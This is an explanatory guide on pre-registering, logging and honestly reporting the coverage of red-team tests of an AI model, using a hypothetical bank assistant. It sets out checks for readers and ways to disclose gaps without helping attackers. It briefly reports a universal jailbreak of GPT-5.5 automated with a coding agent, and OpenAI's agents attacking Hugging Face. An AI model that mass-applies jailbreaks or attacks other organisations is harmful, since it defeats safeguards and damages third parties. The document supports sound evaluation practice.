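A team starts writing its coverage statement before the first attack. If it waits for the results, it has to reconstruct what it meant to test, and by then it knows which version of the plan would make the results look best. Suppose the bank that tested eight of 180 combinations had hired an outside firm to attack its assistant for two weeks in June 2026.

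### From the plan to the log

The bank and the firm first list everything the product offers (six risk areas, five languages, three modalities and two deployment surfaces) and mark what they intend to test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests questions for this stage, including what features a system has, how they could fail, and which risks its guardrails don't address. The bank plans to test all six risk areas in English and Spanish, with text and images, in the chat app, which makes 6 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 24 combinations. The other 156 are recorded as exclusions from the first day, while the people who chose them still remember their reasons.

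The plan needs a date, and someone outside the testing team should keep a copy. The plan should also state what result would change the bank's decision, for example that one leaked customer record would stop the launch. McCaslin and colleagues give an example from biology, in which a developer registers with an outside body, before testing, that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills. A developer that sets the threshold after testing can choose one its model has already met.

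During testing, the team logs every change to the plan on the day it happens. The bank's log has three entries.

| Date | Change | Reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Spanish only for fraud and customer data | Spanish-speaking tester available for two days | Testing firm |
| 10 June | Images only for fraud, in English | Image uploads had failed in the test app until that day | Testing firm |
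| 11 June | No tests of customers in crisis | No time before the launch meeting | Bank's release manager |

The last column matters most for the third entry, because the manager who dropped the crisis tests also had to approve the launch.

### From the log to the statement

When testing ends, someone counts the attempts in each combination and compares the counts with the plan. The testers attempted eight of the 24 planned combinations, and the three log entries give the reasons they didn't attempt the other 16. If the log gave no reason for one of those 16, the honest wording would be "planned, no attempts, reason unknown". The comparison can also reveal unplanned attempts, which belong in the statement as additions.

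The statement then lists what was not tested and why. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, asks auditors to describe exclusions in a "Scope" section, with a rationale such as resource constraints, inapplicability or denial of access. A firm may find it awkward to write that its client denied it access, so the contract should allow the firm in advance to say so. A list of all 172 untested combinations would be too long to be useful, but many share a cause and can be grouped. One line about Arabic, Hindi and Tagalog covers 108 of them.

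The team then states the exclusions on the same page as the headline result, preferably in the same sentence. McCaslin and colleagues apply a strict version of this rule when they score reports, giving no credit for information that a developer published elsewhere but left out of the report. The bank's press office also needs a one-sentence version that includes the limits, because otherwise it will write its own.

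Finally, the bank updates the statement when the product changes. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting AI evaluations, has a place for "obsolescence criteria", the conditions under which a result goes out of date. If the bank switches to a new model, its old counts describe an assistant that customers no longer use. If it adds a filter, it might need to repeat only some of the tests. Adding Portuguese would leave every result intact but raise the number of combinations from 180 to 216, so the bank would add the 36 new combinations to its exclusions.

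OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a similar practice at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change, then evaluated models again under the new setup.

The log remains useful after publication because a reader may question an exclusion years later. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

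### Who writes and signs each part

When an outside team does the testing, neither side knows enough to sign the whole statement. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that hired evaluators fill in the parts they know best, such as how they built the test. The bank and the outside team could divide the work like this.

| Part of the statement | Who writes it | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| What the product offers | Bank | Bank |
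| Planned scope | Bank and firm | Both, before testing |
| Attempts, results and known limitations | Firm | Firm |
| Reason for each exclusion | Whoever made the decision | The same side |
| Match between the tested and released versions | Bank | Bank's release manager |
| Redactions and unresolved disagreements | Firm | Both |

The firm can't attest that the version it tested matches the one the bank releases, because it doesn't control what the bank releases. It should also state what access it had. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that auditors need a minimum level of access to give reasonable assurance, and that with less they can offer only limited assurance.

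A signed coverage statement is of little use if the firm that signed it can't publish it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from agreements that require outside assessors to submit publications for written approval. OpenAI says it checks the publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The two largest developers' terms were still under negotiation in October 2026. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over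 the full text and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

The bank and the firm could avoid most of this argument with one contract clause allowing the firm to publish what it did not test. Such a list rarely contains trade secrets. If the two sides still disagree, the statement should record the disagreement and the reasons for any redactions, as the Financial Express column *Question mark over AI giants' audits* recommends.

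METR and Redwood Research disclosed outside influence of this kind after investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters reports that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback, but stood by their findings. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls. Readers need this kind of disclosure, even though few testing firms would want to make it about a client.

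### The bank's finished statement

> Red-team coverage of our assistant, release 3.1, in the chat app, 1–12 June 2026
>
> An outside firm made 2,140 attempts to get harmful output and got none. The attempts covered eight of the 180 combinations of risk, language, input and route open to our customers. We have no results for the other 172.

| Risk area | English text | Spanish text | English images |
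|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 400 (0.75%) | 60 (4.9%) | 20 (13.9%) |
| Leaks of customer data | 400 (0.75%) | 60 (4.9%) | Not tested |
| Debt advice, discrimination, fees | 400 each (0.75%) | Not tested | Not tested |

> Brackets show the highest harm rate that fits each result at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent and representative. We did not test replies to customers in crisis because we ran out of time; that test is due by 31 July. We did not test Arabic, Hindi or Tagalog because we had no fluent tester, audio because the testing tools could not send it, or the programming interface because it was outside the firm's contract. Spanish images and the gaps in the table went untested because of an upload fault and because we had a Spanish-speaking tester for only two days. The exercise had two known limitations. The same six testers made all the attempts, so their methods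 overlap, and our filters were on, so we cannot tell what the model would do without them. We released the version the firm tested, and this statement lapses if we change the model, its instructions, filters or tools. The testing firm signs for the attempts, results, limitations and its own changes to the plan, and the bank's release manager signs for the rest.

Readers can see from the 13.9% beside the 20 image attempts that they should not count images as properly tested. The crisis tests have a due date, so anyone can check in August whether the bank ran them.

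### A misleading summary made of true sentences

The bank could describe the same exercise like this:

> An outside firm red-teamed our assistant before launch. Its six testers speak seven languages between them. They tried to make the assistant help with fraud, leak customer data and give harmful debt advice, using text and images in English and Spanish. None of their 2,140 attempts produced harmful output. We have instructed the assistant to pass customers in crisis to trained staff. Customers can use it in five languages, by text, image or voice. Like any AI system, it can make mistakes.

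Every sentence is true.

| Sentence | What it omits or implies |
|---|---|
| An outside firm red-teamed it | Omits that the contract left out the programming interface |
| Testers speak seven languages | Implies tests in seven languages; they used two |
| Three risks, text and images, two languages | Implies 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations; they tried six of these |
| None of 2,140 attempts | Omits that 93% were in English text and only 20 used images |
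| Instructed to pass on customers in crisis | Implies that it does so; nobody checked |
| Five languages, by text, image or voice | Implies that the results apply to all of them |
| It can make mistakes | Sounds like a limitation but identifies no gap |

The second sentence has a real counterpart. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes working on GPT-4o with more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. These figures describe the testers and suggest a diverse team, but a reader can't tell from them how many attempts anyone made in Tagalog, for example. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-4o system card for a detailed description.

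### Checks for a reader

If a coverage statement lists only what the team tested and names no exclusions, a reader should treat everything else as untested and place no confidence in the product in those areas. Exclusions listed without reasons are a milder warning. A claim that there were no exclusions should lower confidence more than either, since no exercise covers everything.

The totals in a coverage statement should break down by combination, as the bank's do (5 × 400 + 2 × 60 + 20 = 2,140). Reuel and colleagues built a similar breakdown for benchmarks. In their example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH rests on its accuracy in the "advanced-math" part of a version called MATH-500. If a red-team report gives only totals, a reader should have little confidence in the result for any one language or modality, since nearly all the attempts may have been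 in another.

A reader should check whether the tested version matches the released one. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers, for example, worked over several months with snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. Early access helps testers find faults while there is time to fix them, but a clean result from an early snapshot is weaker evidence about the released model. If the statement gives no version, or just says "before launch", a reader should have less confidence in every number in it. If an early version failed, the reader should check whether anyone repeated the attack after the fix.

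One check is whether the conclusion goes beyond the tested area. Words like "safe", "secure" and "robust" should lower confidence in it unless the same sentence limits their scope. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are very informative outside the specific settings of a test.

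The attackers' skill and budget also limit the conclusion. OpenAI warns that a test with weaker methods than a real attacker would use may support only the narrower claim that a system resists simpler prompting. It cites AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, in which experts found a universal jailbreak and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build software that applied it across many harmful requests. The bank's result came from six people over two weeks, so "withstands expert attackers" would be too strong a claim, even if limited to fraud in English text.

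To check that the scope was fixed before testing, the reader should look for a dated plan and the name of someone outside the team who holds a copy. The plan may be in a separate document, since Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a test to preregistration systems, where researchers file their plans in advance. Without such a plan, the team could have dropped an area after seeing bad results there. The remaining counts may still be accurate, but the reader can't tell from them whether the team reported everything it found. The reader should also question a plan that matches the record perfectly, because two weeks of testing rarely go exactly to plan and somebody may have written the plan afterwards.

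A version mismatch is the most serious of these faults because it weakens the whole statement, while missing exclusions leave the results for the tested combinations intact. Two people at a company buying the product could run the checks separately and compare answers. If two careful buyers disagree about whether a statement covers Arabic, its wording is too vague. McCaslin and colleagues similarly had five people score two model reports with a draft of their standard, then clarified its wording.

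### Whether a list of gaps helps attackers

A charity that serves Hindi speakers may lack the skill or permission to run its own attacks, so it may depend on a bank to publish "we did not test Hindi". The bank might worry that this statement invites attackers to write in Hindi, but they can try Hindi anyway.

The bank can publish its gaps by risk area, language, modality and surface, as long as anyone can see these in the product. It should withhold details that would show someone how to attack the system. For example, it can say "We did not test images in Spanish", but it should not say "our filter does not read text hidden in image files", because that tells an attacker how to get past the filter.

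People who need more detail can receive it privately. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers or owners of the system. For the bank, these tiers might look like this.

| Audience | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Public | The coverage statement |
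| Regulator, and partner companies under a confidentiality agreement | The dated plan, the log and the testers' instructions |
| The bank's engineers and the model's developer | Any prompts that worked, with full transcripts |

Researchers and developers already use tiers like these. Feffer and colleagues described their simulated attacks publicly but printed only shortened extracts of the harmful replies. They keep the full set private, offer it on request to researchers and affected developers' safety teams, and promise to notify the developers of the five target models before any release. OpenAI publishes summaries of outside assessments in its system cards and has allowed some assessors, including METR, to publish fuller reports after reviewing them.

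Redactions can also show readers how much is missing. In a sample test item, McCaslin and colleagues replace dangerous laboratory steps with a note that four protocol steps of about 600 words have been removed. They propose that developers show details too sensitive to print to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

The objection is partly valid when a gap is both serious and easy to exploit. If the bank realised after launch that nobody had tested the programming interface for leaks of customer data, it could reasonably test the interface or close it before announcing the gap. But it should set a deadline and immediately tell the partner companies that use the interface.

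### Where the list can stop

Nobody can list everything an exercise left out. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a testing system with more than 45 attack strategies but says that no fixed catalogue can be complete, because new kinds of attack keep emerging.

A coverage statement can deal with this by declaring a finite list and naming its source. The bank's product has 180 combinations because of choices the bank made, so that list is finite. Attack methods have no such limit, so the bank can name the ones its testers used and state that it has no evidence about others. It can also set aside time for open-ended attacks, which may reveal a risk that belongs on the next list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores this search for unknown risks separately from the reasons for excluding known ones.

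Whoever draws up a finite list can make coverage look better by shortening it. If the bank merged Arabic, Hindi and Tagalog into "other languages", it would have 108 combinations instead of 180, and its coverage would rise from 4.4% to 7.4% without any new tests. Readers should therefore pay more attention to the named gaps than to the percentage, and compare the list with what the bank advertises to customers.

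### Disclaimers that fit any report

Sceptics can fairly say that companies will meet any demand for a coverage statement with general disclaimers such as "testing cannot cover every scenario".

Whoever commissions or requires the statement can make that harder by asking specific questions. McCaslin and colleagues preferred to ask, for example, whether a report describes the question-writers' experience in the field, and deliberately avoided vague prompts such as whether it describes how a test was developed. For the bank, "Which of your customers' languages did nobody test?" works better than "Describe any limitations", because the answer has to be a list of languages or "none".

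If a sentence could appear unchanged in another company's report, the author should make it specific or delete it. For example, the author could replace "The assistant may respond differently to images" with "Testers made only 20 attempts with images, all about fraud."

Specific exclusions can become boilerplate too if a company copies them from one release to the next. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. Dates and named decision-makers make copying easier to spot. If the bank's next three statements all give "no time" as the reason for not testing replies to customers in crisis, a reader can conclude that the bank has decided not to test them.
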